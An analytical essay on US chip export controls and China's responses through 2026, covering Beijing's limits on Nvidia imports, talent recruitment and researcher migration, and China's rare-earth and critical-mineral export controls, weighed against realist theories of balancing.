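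### Why Beijing might refuse chips that its companies need

Beijing may have learned from the earlier bans that Washington could cut off supply again. If so, we would expect it to keep paying for Chinese chips and keep American ones out of critical systems, and it has done both. But fear of another ban is also a reason to buy as much as possible while the offer lasts, as Chinese companies did with foreign high-bandwidth memory in 2024. Installed accelerators keep working after a ban, so this fear explains Beijing's support for Huawei better than its refusal of Nvidia. A hidden off-switch would make installed chips unsafe too, but if Beijing really believed there was one, it probably would not have let its leading AI companies train on the H200.

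Beijing may instead be balancing against American power whatever terms Washington offers. If so, it should accept foreign chips that add to China's strength, refuse those that hold back a Chinese substitute, and pay little attention to changes in American policy. The turn in July 2026 fits this fairly well. The US terms had been in place since January, so a new American concession does not explain it. The analysts Feng quotes point to a shortage of chips for training advanced models, which the imports would "temporarily ease" while Chinese chipmakers caught up.

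Beijing may simply have been bargaining, and protecting its own companies while buying what it most needed. In that case, quotas would depend on the task, and weak chips would face more resistance than strong ones. That is close to what happened. Huawei could already make chips that calculated faster than the H20, and officials pushed the H20 almost completely out of the market. They allowed a quota of H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest. There is less evidence of bargaining. The US made no known concession in exchange for the July approvals, and the Shenzhen summit in November left the dispute over AI chips unchanged.

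Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, combines these explanations. In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Bresnick (2026) argues that Beijing wants to keep access to the best American chips while building its own industry, which he calls a "portfolio approach". When he wrote in June, Beijing had not yet approved any H200 imports. It later gave limited approvals, as his argument would lead one to expect, though he already knew that officials were considering them.

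Protection and balancing are hard to tell apart because protecting a young chip industry is one of the main ways a state would build up its strength. An unconditional, long-term offer of Nvidia's best chips, which Washington has never made, would make them easier to distinguish. A government that was mainly bargaining might accept the offer and let Huawei's market share shrink. If Waltz is right, Beijing would still limit imports.

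### An offer that could be withdrawn

Walt's threat-based theory implies that China should reduce its effort when American pressure eases, but China did not. This counts against the theory only if Chinese leaders thought the pressure had really eased. They had little reason to think so, since Washington expanded the Entity List a month after licensing the H20. Bresnick writes that China knows the United States could restrict its access at any time, and that a temporary pause "does not change that expectation".

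The United States was also sending mixed signals, so an observer in Beijing could have found evidence for very different views of American intentions. While Kessler was hurrying H200 approvals through, other officials wanted tighter controls. According to Rhodium Group, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the remote-access rule. A week after the rule, the Commerce Department put the chip-rental company Megaspeed on the Entity List.

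Nvidia then stopped selling AI chips to China. Kress gave no reason, but at least two are plausible. One is the change in leadership. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales for months, had resigned the week before in a scandal linked to Megaspeed, and Caixin finds his successors markedly more cautious about China. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, spoke of "national security dynamics" changing its market, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Another possible reason is that Beijing was still blocking large imports, so Nvidia may have given up on a market it could barely enter.

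Either way, a Chinese company that had planned around the H200 would have lost its supplier about three months after the first reported deliveries. That seems to justify Beijing's caution, unless that caution drove Nvidia away.

The reopening refutes the claim that China pursues self-reliance only while it cannot buy American chips. But it is a weak test of what China would do without the controls, because it cannot show how China would behave if it trusted the supply.

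### Companies and the state want different things

Chinese technology companies would have bought far more than Beijing let them. By the end of October 2026, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. Three people told Reuters that small quantities of H200s had entered China through intermediaries and indirect routes.

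The companies also turned to a weaker chip that needs no US licence. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of Nvidia's new RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list price, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Kwon puts orders from all Chinese companies above six million, twice what Nvidia can supply to the whole world in 2027. The card performs about as well as the RTX 6000D that the same companies rejected a year earlier, so their need for computing power must have grown considerably.

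The order figures surely overstate demand. Nvidia has told some customers to expect only 5–10% of what they requested, and buyers who expect rationing have good reason to request more than they need. Commercial shipments are not due until early 2027, and Beijing could still restrict them.

Realists usually treat a state as a single actor, and this simplification works reasonably well for Beijing's import policy. Chinese companies wanted to buy US chips, the government wanted them not to, and the government mostly prevailed. Taliaferro would see this as state power, since Beijing made some of the country's richest companies give up profitable computing power for a national aim. A government with less control over its companies might have wanted the same policy but failed to enforce it.

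The simplification is less useful for predicting how much computing power China will have. Companies that cannot import H200s can smuggle chips or rent them abroad. China's government can be fully committed to self-reliance while its best AI companies delay it for as long as they can.

### Does selling chips keep China dependent?

The main strategic argument for selling is that Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia's chips will keep writing software for them, which deprives Huawei of customers and lets Washington threaten to cut off the supply. Huang called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country" in April 2026, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology. Within weeks of his remark,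 Chinese officials began warning companies against buying the H20.

The argument is right that Chinese companies depend on Nvidia, as the prices they pay for smuggled servers show. But they depend on it because Huawei cannot yet make enough good chips, and American sales would prolong that dependence only if they reduced Chinese investment or took customers from Huawei. The state did not invest less when Nvidia's chips were available. It launched the largest phase of the Big Fund in May 2024, while Nvidia was freely selling the H20. The H200s would not have taken much business from Huawei in 2026 either, because a shortage of memory, not a lack of customers, was limiting Huawei's output, and Beijing was steering the imports towards training.

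The argument that selling to China holds back its domestic industry has worked better for lithography. Foundries that could buy from ASML had little need for Chinese machines, and Beijing let them buy. Sales can hold back a Chinese industry only while the Chinese government allows them, and it has stopped allowing them for AI chips.

Bresnick concludes that Washington should tighten the controls, because strict ones would now "do little to further" China's push for self-sufficiency but would slow its AI development. He may be right about the state, which was already pushing hard, but he probably underestimates the effect on companies. After the remote-access rule, companies said they planned to adopt domestic chips faster, which suggests that many had been holding back while they could still rent Nvidia's.

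Washington can get leverage from China's dependence only by threatening to cut off supply, and each threat gives Beijing another reason to end that dependence. A threat might still be useful if held in reserve for a real crisis, but Washington used the H20 in a tariff dispute.

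## Scientists and engineers: talent programmes and home-grown research

Beijing shut most of Nvidia's chips out of China within a few months, but training someone who can design a competing chip takes about ten years, from the start of university to the end of a doctorate. Most of the senior people now working on Chinese chips and AI therefore began their training long before October 2022. If the controls have strengthened China's workforce so far, they must have done so mainly by changing where already trained people chose to work.

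### Recruiting abroad

China launched the Thousand Talents programme in 2008 to attract leading scientists from foreign laboratories and added a version for younger researchers in 2011, according to *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford University research centre. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Khang (2025) gave official Chinese figures of 5,208 recruits to Thousand Talents by 2015 and at least 60,000 to all national and local programmes between 2008 and 2016.

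Many of these recruits never moved to China. In a sample of 501 early Thousand Talents participants, 73.5% were part-time, according to the National Academies' *International Talent Programs in the Changing Global Environment* (2024). Some may have set up a laboratory in China that mirrored their American one. The 60,000 therefore overstates how many people China gained. But part-time recruits worried Washington more than full-time ones, because someone who goes back and forth can pass on new knowledge with each visit.

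China stopped promoting its Thousand Talents programme in 2018, while US authorities were investigating scientists, and quietly revived it two years later as Qiming, according to a Reuters investigation carried in the South China Morning Post's *Tech war*. The industry ministry supervises Qiming, and some recruits have received housing subsidies and signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan (roughly $400,000 to $700,000), according to The Asia Business Daily's *China Secretly Strives to Secure Overseas Semiconductor Talent Amid US Pressure*. The revival came after the ZTE ban and the Huawei listing, as the threat-based theory would predict. But Qiming serves much the same purpose as Thousand Talents, so it looks more like the same programme under a less conspicuous name than an additional effort.

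Some evidence suggests that such programmes work. SCCEI's *Evaluating the Success of China’s “Young Thousand Talents” STEM Recruitment Program* describes a study that compared 399 of the early recruits to the younger scientists' programme with 73 people who had turned down its offers, and matched the recruits with similar scientists abroad. The recruits went on to publish more than those who stayed overseas, according to Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023). However, people who expected to do well in China may have been more likely to accept, and publication counts don't measure improvements in factory yields.

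Companies also recruit engineers for factory experience that universities do not provide. Liang Mong-song, who had worked at TSMC and Samsung, became co-chief executive of SMIC in 2017, before the ZTE ban. The team behind China's EUV prototype included former ASML engineers.

### Degrees, visas and travel limits

China's universities rushed to open AI programmes after the national AI strategy of July 2017. MIT Technology Review's *China's path to AI domination has a problem* attributes much of the jump in Chinese-educated authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, between 2017 and 2018 to this rush. New undergraduate programmes can hardly be the reason, because they could not have produced graduates within a year. The longer trend, from about 100 such authors in 2009 to nearly 1,000 in 2018, is more informative.

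| Measure | Began | Position relative to US controls |
|---|---|---|
| Thousand Talents | 2008 | Before all of them |
| Thousand Talents for younger scientists | 2011 | Before all of them |
| Wave of AI degree programmes | From 2017 | Started before the ZTE ban |
| Qiming | About 2020 | After the Huawei listing, before October 2022 |
| Integrated circuits as a separate university discipline | End of 2020 | After the Huawei listing, before October 2022 |
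| K visa | October 2025 | After October 2022 |
| Travel approval for leading AI staff at private companies | 2026 | After October 2022 |

The K visa lets young foreign science and technology graduates come to China without an invitation from an employer. China announced it in August 2025, a month before the Trump administration imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas for skilled workers, so it was not a response to that fee. *The PRC's 15th Five-Year Plan*, by Strider, a company that sells intelligence on such programmes, describes a proposed "New Thousand Talents Program" through which the city of Beijing would recruit 1,000 top scientists, mainly from the United States and Europe.

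China also restricts travel to stop people and knowledge from leaving. It has long applied these limits to nuclear scientists and managers of state-owned companies. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed approval to go abroad. By late September officials were telling some AI and chip executives that their spouses and children needed it too, even for short trips, according to unnamed Bloomberg sources cited in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026). Between the two reports, new State Council rules took effect that let officials bar people from leaving if they endanger China's "industrial or technological security". Analysts quoted in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) think the wording gives officials wide discretion.

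Officials became more worried about losing technology and talent after Meta bought the Chinese-founded AI company Manus for $2 billion, a deal that Beijing later forced it to undo, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). Export controls therefore do not seem to be the immediate cause of the travel limits. Still, the limits illustrate what Jeffrey Taliaferro calls state power, because the government is extracting skill from its society by restricting where skilled people can go. They could also backfire by deterring Chinese researchers abroad from accepting Qiming offers, since their families might not be able to leave again.

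### Who stays and who returns

China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined, according to The Economist's *China's lead in the battle for AI talent*. For this analysis, the magazine traced the education of almost 4,000 researchers who wrote 600 randomly chosen papers from NeurIPS 2025, following the method of earlier studies by the think tank MacroPolo. Half took their first degree in China, up from 29% in 2019. Among researchers with Chinese first degrees, the share still in China rose from about a third in 2019 to 58% in 2022 and 68% in 2025.

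The share staying in China therefore rose by about eight percentage points a year up to 2022, and by little more than three a year after that. The faster rise came before the October 2022 controls, since papers for that year's conference were due in May. The pandemic probably exaggerated that rise by keeping students at home. Even so, nothing in these figures suggests that the chip controls sped up the trend.

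NeurIPS authors are an imperfect sample. Chinese academics need conference papers for promotion, while many of the best American researchers work at companies that publish little. Chip engineers publish even less, and there are few comparable counts of them.

Most Chinese researchers already established in the United States have stayed. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) covers 100 NeurIPS 2019 authors who had first degrees from China and worked or studied at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, so even a few returns can matter a great deal. But the main change since 2019 seems to be that fewer talented students leave China.

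DeepSeek shows how much a company can do with researchers who never left China. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution examined the 356 researchers named on its seven main papers and could trace the careers of 271. Of these, 145 (53.5%) had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions, slightly down from 55.2% in a count a year earlier. The Economist reports that no core contributor to DeepSeek's R1 model held a foreign degree. Foreign experience was still valuable to the company. The 80 researchers who had spent time at an American institution were its most cited group, and most of them are now in China.

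Tech Buzz China's *China AI Atlas* reports even higher retention, finding that 79% of AI researchers with Chinese doctorates now work in China. But its sample includes only researchers with a Chinese affiliation, so it probably misses many who left. More usefully, it finds that people who study abroad tend to return seven to ten years later. On that schedule, many of those returning in 2026 finished their doctorates before the Huawei listing.

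Headcounts are also a poor guide to what scientists and engineers can achieve. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, argues that skills become a national advantage only within institutions that can turn them into knowledge and products. This matters especially in chipmaking, where engineers need modern lithography machines to practise on.

### Chinese pull and American push

Chinese scientists were returning from the United States in growing numbers well before Washington put much pressure on them. More than 4,500 Chinese researchers went home in 2017, roughly double the number in 2010, according to a study of journal authors reported by Physics World. The most likely reasons are better jobs and laboratories in China, along with the talent programmes. But China's appeal has limits, since Silicon Valley often pays two or three times as much as the big Chinese technology companies,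 according to Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026).

In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to investigations of many academics of Chinese descent. Several prominent cases collapsed. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them.

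A study summarised by ICAS, a Washington think tank, found that the number of scientists of Chinese descent leaving the United States rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, with a 75% increase after the Initiative began. If the 75% compares 2018 with 2021, departures grew by about 7% a year before the Initiative and about 20% a year after it. At the earlier rate, about 800 fewer scientists would have left in 2021. Two-thirds of those who left that year went to China, so the extra departures would have brought it roughly 540 scientists across all fields. The pandemic makes this estimate uncertain, but faster growth after the Initiative began is better evidence that the United States pushed scientists to leave than the overall rise is.

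The United States has since become less attractive to AI researchers in general. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* shows that the net inflow of leading AI authors and inventors fell by 92% between 2022 and 2025. The data exclude talent in China, so they cannot show that China gained the people the United States lost. For the same reason, Chinese recruitment is unlikely to explain the fall, and American visa uncertainty and research cuts are more plausible causes. A CNN tally by McCarthy, Jiang and Xiong found at least 85 US-based scientists who had joined Chinese institutions full-time since the start of 2024, more than half of them in 2025.

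The chip controls caused none of this American push, although they and the China Initiative both grew out of the view that China is a dangerous rival. A scientist who leaves Princeton because a grant disappeared strengthens China with little effort from Beijing, so realists would have trouble counting the move as internal balancing.

### The rule on US persons

Under the October 2022 controls, US citizens, permanent residents and anyone living in the United States needed a licence from 12 October to support the development or production of chips at advanced Chinese factories. This was the first time US export controls on China had extended to individuals, Fortune (2022) reported, and it could have affected hundreds of executives and specialists.

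The rule caught the Chinese industry by surprise. American toolmakers pulled their staff out of Chinese factories. The market research firm IDTechEx wrote in Semiconductor Digest that American employees had reportedly resigned from Yangtze Memory, ChangXin Memory and other companies. Chinese Americans in senior technical posts had to give up either their jobs or their US citizenship, a choice one investor called "inhuman" in a Caixin report carried by Sixth Tone. Later, TechSpot's *The US is allowing some Americans to continue working* reported that the rule would probably affect fewer people than the industry had first feared.

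There seems to be no statistical estimate of the rule's effect on Chinese output, and one would be hard to make because Washington cut off equipment, components and repairs in the same week. Any of these measures could have caused a slowdown at Yangtze Memory. In principle the rule should have hurt output, because experienced engineers have the tacit knowledge that Andrea and Mauro Gilli think imitators lack. But anyone who gave up US citizenship to keep a job in Shanghai became a more permanent part of China's industry.

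### The science behind Chinese patents

Chen and Esposito (2026), in *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, tried to measure how far Chinese inventors depend on American science. They looked for scientific phrases that patents share with earlier papers instead of relying on citations, which in Chinese patents favour Chinese-language work and are sparse before 2010.

One study searched machine-translated titles and abstracts of 6.7 million Chinese invention patents for terms from a dictionary of 27 million scientific phrases, such as "copper redox". For each phrase in a patent, it found every paper that had used the same phrase at least a year earlier. It then divided the phrase's weight equally among those papers and assigned each paper to the country of its last author. If 100 earlier papers used a phrase, 26 of them Chinese and 17 American, China received 26% of the weight and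 the United States 17%.

Those are the overall results for 2025. In 2000 China's share was 1% and the American share was 32%. China overtook the United States in 2021, and by 2025 it also led in semiconductors and AI. The United States kept a small lead in high-performance computing, quantum technology and biotechnology.

This measure tracks where scientists publish, not what inventors read. If an American team discovers something and fifty Chinese teams later write about it, China gets nearly all the credit, even if the inventor learned it from the American paper. China's share would therefore rise with its output of papers, even if inventors worked as before. Chen and Esposito get similar results when they count only papers in leading journals, but that does not remove this problem.

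Their second test avoids this problem by crediting each phrase only to the country where it first appeared. For phrases more than ten years old, China's share in 2025 was 3%, compared with 41% for the United States, and neither share had changed much. For newer phrases, China's share rose from 7% in 2000 to 46% in 2025, while the American share fell from 21% to 12%. China took the lead in 2017, a year before the ZTE ban and five years before the October 2022 controls. Some of this rise may come from Chinese laboratories that coin a term in a paper and then patent the same work.

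This trend began before the controls, and Chen and Esposito do not test whether it sped up after 2019 or 2022. They cite a 2025 working paper in which J. Wang, X. Li and Y. Wang argue that geopolitical tensions accelerated Chinese companies' use of science. That would not show that the companies used more Chinese science in particular.

Even a huge increase in Chinese research after October 2022 would also barely show up in patents yet. The median gap between a linked paper and the patent's grant is 12.3 years, so a patent granted in 2025 draws largely on research from around 2013 or earlier.

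Chen and Esposito conclude that restricting China's access to American science is losing its effect, but their evidence does not extend to chipmaking machines.

Given the long trend, China would have had many more capable engineers by 2026 even without the controls. The controls may, however, have changed what those engineers work on. A designer who would once have joined an American company's Shanghai office may now work on Huawei's Ascend chips. Migration data would not show this change, because the designer lives in the same city either way.

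## China's export controls on rare earths and critical minerals

Besides building up its own chip industry, China has answered US restrictions by limiting exports of metals that American, European and Japanese factories need. Since July 2023 it has required export licences for more than a dozen minerals, including several used in chips, radars and electric motors. These controls may affect what Washington is willing to deny China, although they don't increase China's supply of chips. They also allow a test of the US controls' effects with the roles reversed. If cutting off a rival's supply speeds up the growth of its home industry, China's controls should have sped up the growth of Western mining and refining.

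### Mines, refineries and magnets

Rare earths are 17 metals that are fairly common in the Earth's crust but seldom concentrated enough to mine at a profit. Permanent magnets account for about 95% of industry's rare earth use by value. Electric cars, wind turbines, missiles and ASML's lithography machines all contain these magnets. China's share rises with each step of production. In 2024 it mined 60% of the rare earths used in magnets, refined 91% of them and made 94% of the magnets, according to the International Energy Agency's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*.

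Refining is the hard step because the elements occur together in the same ore and are almost identical chemically. A refinery typically dissolves the concentrated ore in acid and passes it through hundreds of tanks, each of which separates the elements only slightly. The process can leave radioactive waste because many ores also contain thorium and uranium. A country with a mine but no refinery still depends on countries that can refine its ore. The main American mine, at Mountain Pass in California, sent 98% of its output to China in 2019 for lack of processing capacity, according to *Chained to China* by the USCC, the commission that advises the US Congress on relations with China.

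Gallium and germanium, used in radar chips and fibre-optic cables, are mostly by-products. Companies recover gallium from aluminium production and germanium from zinc or coal ash, so they can't simply open a gallium mine to increase supply. China refines nearly all the world's gallium and about 74% of its germanium.

This dominance is fairly recent. In 1990 Western countries still did most rare-earth mining, almost 90% of gallium refining and more than half of germanium refining. In *Beijing's critical raw material weapon*, a study for the EU Institute for Security Studies, Teer (2026) attributes the change to subsidies, cheap energy, loose environmental rules and demand from China's large manufacturing sector. He cites an estimate that state support for rare earths alone came to $9–10 billion between 2010 and 2019. China has also banned exports of several refining and magnet-making technologies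 since 2008. The IEA finds that refineries outside the dominant country now cost 20% to over 150% more to build and about 50% more to run.

### From gallium to foreign-made goods

The USCC and Teer match each Chinese control with the foreign measure that seems to have prompted it.

| Date | Chinese control | Likely trigger |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | US chip controls of October 2022, or the Dutch and Japanese controls that followed |
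| October 2023 | Licences for graphite | Tighter US chip controls, three days earlier |
| August 2024 | Licences for antimony | US talks with allies about chipmaking tools |
| December 2024 | Ban on sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States; stricter graphite checks | US controls on memory and tools, the same month |
| February 2025 | Licences for some products of tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, indium and molybdenum | 10% US tariff, three days earlier |
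| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them | US "reciprocal" tariffs, two days earlier |
| October 2025 | Licences for five more rare earths, battery items and some foreign-made goods | US rule on subsidiaries of listed firms, ten days earlier |

US tariffs triggered China's export controls of February and April 2025. The most damaging of these measures, the restrictions on seven rare earths, was therefore not a response to the chip controls.

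A licence requirement, unlike a ban, lets China's commerce ministry approve an application quickly, refuse it or leave it pending for months. Most of the requirements apply to exports to every country, probably because American companies could otherwise buy the same materials through Japan or Europe. But the December 2024 ban singled out the United States, and Beijing forbade companies in other countries to pass the materials on to American buyers.

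The rules of 9 October 2025 went much further, requiring a Chinese licence to trade certain goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths accounted for 0.1% or more of their value, or if the maker had used Chinese rare-earth technology. A magnet made in Japan from Australian ore refined in Malaysia could have needed Beijing's approval if any company involved had used a Chinese process. Teer reports that ministry officials would not confirm to European companies that the rules covered only components such as magnets and not whole cars. Another October rule barred Chinese citizens from helping foreign rare-earth projects without permission, much as Washington had barred Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip factories three years earlier.

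### The truce and its extensions

Beijing never applied most of the October rules. After Xi and Trump met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, Beijing suspended them for a year, and Washington suspended its rule on subsidiaries. Beijing also suspended the December 2024 ban on sales to the United States until 27 November 2026.

China has since extended both suspensions by two months. On 9 November 2026 the commerce ministry extended the suspension of the October rules to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). On 24 November it extended the suspension of the ban on sales to the United States to 27 January, according to Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The US suspension of the subsidiary rule and the wider trade truce also expire on 10 January.

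The suspensions cover less than American statements have implied. Teer (2026), in *Dismantling China's Supply-Chain Weapon*, notes that the White House announced the "de facto removal" of all Chinese controls since 2023, but Beijing never publicly said it would lift the older ones. Exporters still need licences for gallium, germanium, graphite, antimony, the five metals added in February 2025 and the seven rare earths added in April 2025. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Voice of America that China also still prohibits exports to US military users. Exports of most of the materials recovered after the spring of 2025 but were still well below normal in the first half of 2026.

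The second extension, which kept the ban on hold for two months, is the more surprising one. Eight days earlier Washington had filed its rule on remote access to chips, and Beijing had threatened countermeasures. Beijing's record since 2023 suggested that it would respond with a new mineral control. It may have extended the suspension because it valued the truce more than retaliation, or because two months is short enough to keep the threat credible.

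### Retaliation, deterrence and bargaining

Withholding gallium from an American company does not build up China's own capabilities, so it is not internal balancing. The controls are better understood as retaliation, deterrence or bargaining, which can look alike. Retaliation punishes a rival for a past action, deterrence threatens punishment to prevent a future one, and bargaining withholds something to trade it for a concession.

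Chinese leaders early on described the purpose of the controls as deterrence. In a 2020 speech that the USCC quotes, Xi said China should make foreign production chains more dependent on it as a "countermeasure and deterrent capability" against anyone who cut off its supplies. In a study for the Dutch government, Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues also conclude that the export control system is mainly meant for deterrence and coercion, with some benefits for industrial policy.

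The controls had a poor record as a deterrent at first. Washington tightened its chip rules in October 2023, three months after the gallium controls, and again in December 2024. But successful deterrence can go unnoticed, because the restrictions it prevents are never imposed. Teer thinks Beijing headed off a large expansion of US-led restrictions on ASML in 2025, which is plausible but hard to prove.

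The timing of China's controls fits retaliation best. Beijing repeatedly answered an American measure within ten days, and China's export control law explicitly allows reciprocal measures against countries that "abuse" their own controls. The controls followed American measures much more closely than China's chip spending did. This timing is consistent with Walt's threat-based theory, but governments that do not fear each other also retaliate in trade disputes. A control that follows a tariff by two days therefore shows that Beijing was responding to American conduct, but not that it was balancing against a threat.

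Beijing has since used minerals to bargain over matters unrelated to chips. It pressed the European Union to drop its tariffs on Chinese electric cars while European companies were waiting for rare-earth licences. In early 2026 it stopped some exports to Japan after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that Japanese forces might intervene if China attacked Taiwan. In February and June it also put 40 Japanese organisations on its export control list, according to *From "Apprentice" to Practitioner* (2026) from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

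A few controls had no obvious foreign trigger. In July 2025 China restricted exports of battery technology and of methods for processing lithium and gallium, perhaps just to protect its industrial lead. *Demystifying China's critical minerals strategies* argues that Chinese mineral policy has mainly addressed domestic problems and was not designed as a weapon. That may well be right about how China came to dominate refining, since the subsidies and the 2008 technology bans came long before the chip controls, but it is much less convincing about the licences introduced since 2023.

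It seems better to keep China's use of the controls separate from the system it built to administer them. The system fits a different realist prediction, that states copy the leader. Using the controls could still count as internal balancing if making others more dependent is a way of building economic strength, and Xi's speech gives this some support. But if internal balancing includes every means of hurting a rival, a realist could count almost any hostile act as a success for the theory.

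### Copying the American system

China passed its first comprehensive export control law in 2020 and issued detailed rules for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, in 2024. RSIS estimates that China developed its export control system in little more than five years, while the US took eight decades. China's "unreliable entity list" resembles the US Entity List, and its October 2025 rule on foreign-made goods applies the same idea as the US foreign direct product rule. China also copied the US rule on subsidiaries ten days after BIS published it.

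Chinese officials and scholars openly acknowledge that the controls resemble American ones. In an essay Geopolitechs translated as *Chinese Top Trade Expert*, Cui Fan, a trade law specialist at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, cites this resemblance to defend the October rules as reciprocal. He refers to a comparison by the analyst Paul Triolo, who found that most of the October measures had American precedents.

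China's copying of the American export control system is better evidence of imitation between states than Huawei's copying of Nvidia, which any latecomer might do for profit. But China also had a legal reason to write formal rules. When it cut off rare earths to Japan in 2010, it used informal pressure and export quotas, and the World Trade Organization later ruled against the quotas. Licences that cite national security are easier to defend legally. China probably copied the American system partly because it was effective, and partly because Washington could hardly reject China's national security justification without undermining its own.

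### Shortages and prices

The April 2025 controls did the most damage. Exports of the seven rare earths and of magnets containing them fell sharply in April and May, and some carmakers in the United States, Europe and elsewhere cut production or briefly closed plants. By early September, Beijing had approved 19 of the 141 licence applications that European companies reported to their chamber of commerce in China. Members reported seven production stoppages in August and expected another 46 in September.

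These figures may be too low or too high. Companies that need licences have good reason to keep quiet about their losses, so the chamber probably missed some stoppages. In its later survey, 60% expected moderate or significant disruption, but the survey's percentages count only firms that the controls had affected or were expected to affect. Of 131 companies, 56 said that the controls would not affect them. Customs data have problems too. An expert who compared Chinese and European records of the gallium and germanium trade told Teer that the differences were irreconcilable.

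Prices in China and the rest of the world have diverged. In the spring of 2026, gallium and two heavy rare earths, dysprosium and terbium, cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium cost almost three times as much, according to the IEA. For most buyers, going without the material is far worse than paying more for it. Rare earths make up less than 1% of a car's value, and the IEA calculates that if their price tripled, the cost of the car would rise by only 0.1%. Higher prices hurt magnet makers much more, because rare earths account for about 40% of their costs.

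The price gap also gives foreign companies a reason to manufacture in China. A carmaker needs a licence to export a Chinese magnet but not to export a motor containing one. In the chamber's survey, 11% of the affected companies intended to produce more in their existing Chinese plants. This is the clearest way the controls might add to China's industrial strength, though it helps car factories more than chip foundries.

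The IEA estimates that applying the rare-earth controls in full, including the suspended October rules, would put $6.5 trillion of annual production outside China at risk. That is the value of everything that depends on the materials, so it is best read as an upper limit. Companies would find some substitutes, and China would lose customers it needs.

### Did minerals win concessions?

Teer credits the mineral controls with a reversal in US policy. Washington lowered tariffs, stopped adding technology restrictions for a time and withdrew some existing ones. Cui points to the June 2025 talks in London, where China agreed to review licence applications and the United States agreed to lift several restrictions. Until then, he says, Washington had insisted that export controls were a national security matter and not negotiable.

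The sequence of events makes the gain look smaller. In late May 2025 the United States restricted exports of ethane, aircraft technology and chip design software, reportedly because China was slow to resume rare-earth exports. When Washington lifted the software restriction in July, it was only reversing a measure it had imposed about six weeks earlier. The suspension of the subsidiary rule in November was similar, since each side suspended a measure that was only weeks old. The tariff cuts may also have had another cause, because China had matched the American tariffs with its own.

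Chip sales are the weakest evidence that China's rare earth controls gave it leverage over Washington. Jensen Huang met Trump on 10 July 2025, days before Nvidia announced the H20 licences. Nvidia's lobbying and the US government's share of the sales might have been enough to secure the licences without pressure from the rare earth controls. Beijing also began discouraging purchases of the H20 within weeks, which would be odd if it had used its strongest leverage to get them.

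China's mineral controls probably forced Washington to negotiate over its own export controls, and probably undid the harshest US measures of 2025. But they did not stop the United States from imposing new ones. It expanded the Entity List in September 2025 and restricted rented computing power in November 2026, both times knowing that China could cut off its supply of magnets.

### Japan after 2010

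Japan has had the longest time to respond to Chinese mineral pressure. After a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese coast guard ships near islands both countries claim in September 2010, China informally halted rare-earth exports to Japan, which got more than 90% of its supply from China at the time. Japan soon released the boat's captain. It also put together a 100 billion yen ($1.2 billion) package for foreign mines, stockpiles, recycling and substitutes.

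Some of the money helped the Australian company Lynas begin mining. Lynas now produces just over 7% of the world's mined rare earths. In October 2025 its Japanese partner, the trading company Sojitz, began importing heavy rare earths from Australia as well. Japanese manufacturers also learned to use less, and total demand fell to 30% below its 2010 level.

By 2025 China's share of Japan's supply had fallen to about 60%. Combined with lower demand, this implies that Japan's use of Chinese rare earths fell by about half (60% of 70 is 42, compared with 90 before). Replacing Chinese supply accounts for only part of this fall. Rhodium Group's *Critical Mineral Chokepoints Extend Far Beyond Mining and Refining* suggests that the policy drove some magnet makers to other countries, where they could keep using Chinese materials. If so, part of Japan's dependence shifted to imported magnets and finished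 parts, which the rare-earth figures exclude.

Japan was still vulnerable after fifteen years of effort. When Beijing put pressure on it again in 2026, its targets included TDK, a major Japanese magnet maker. But Japan was much better prepared than the United States, where the response to the 2010 cut-off faded once supplies resumed. The American company Molycorp tried to revive the Mountain Pass mine but went bankrupt in 2015 after Chinese overproduction helped drive down prices.

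### Western substitutes since 2023

The American effort on critical minerals, like China's chip programme, began before the other country's restrictions. Presidents issued orders on critical minerals in 2017, 2020 and 2021, and in 2022 the government used defence production powers to fund graphite projects. None of these measures could have been a response to China's gallium controls of 2023.

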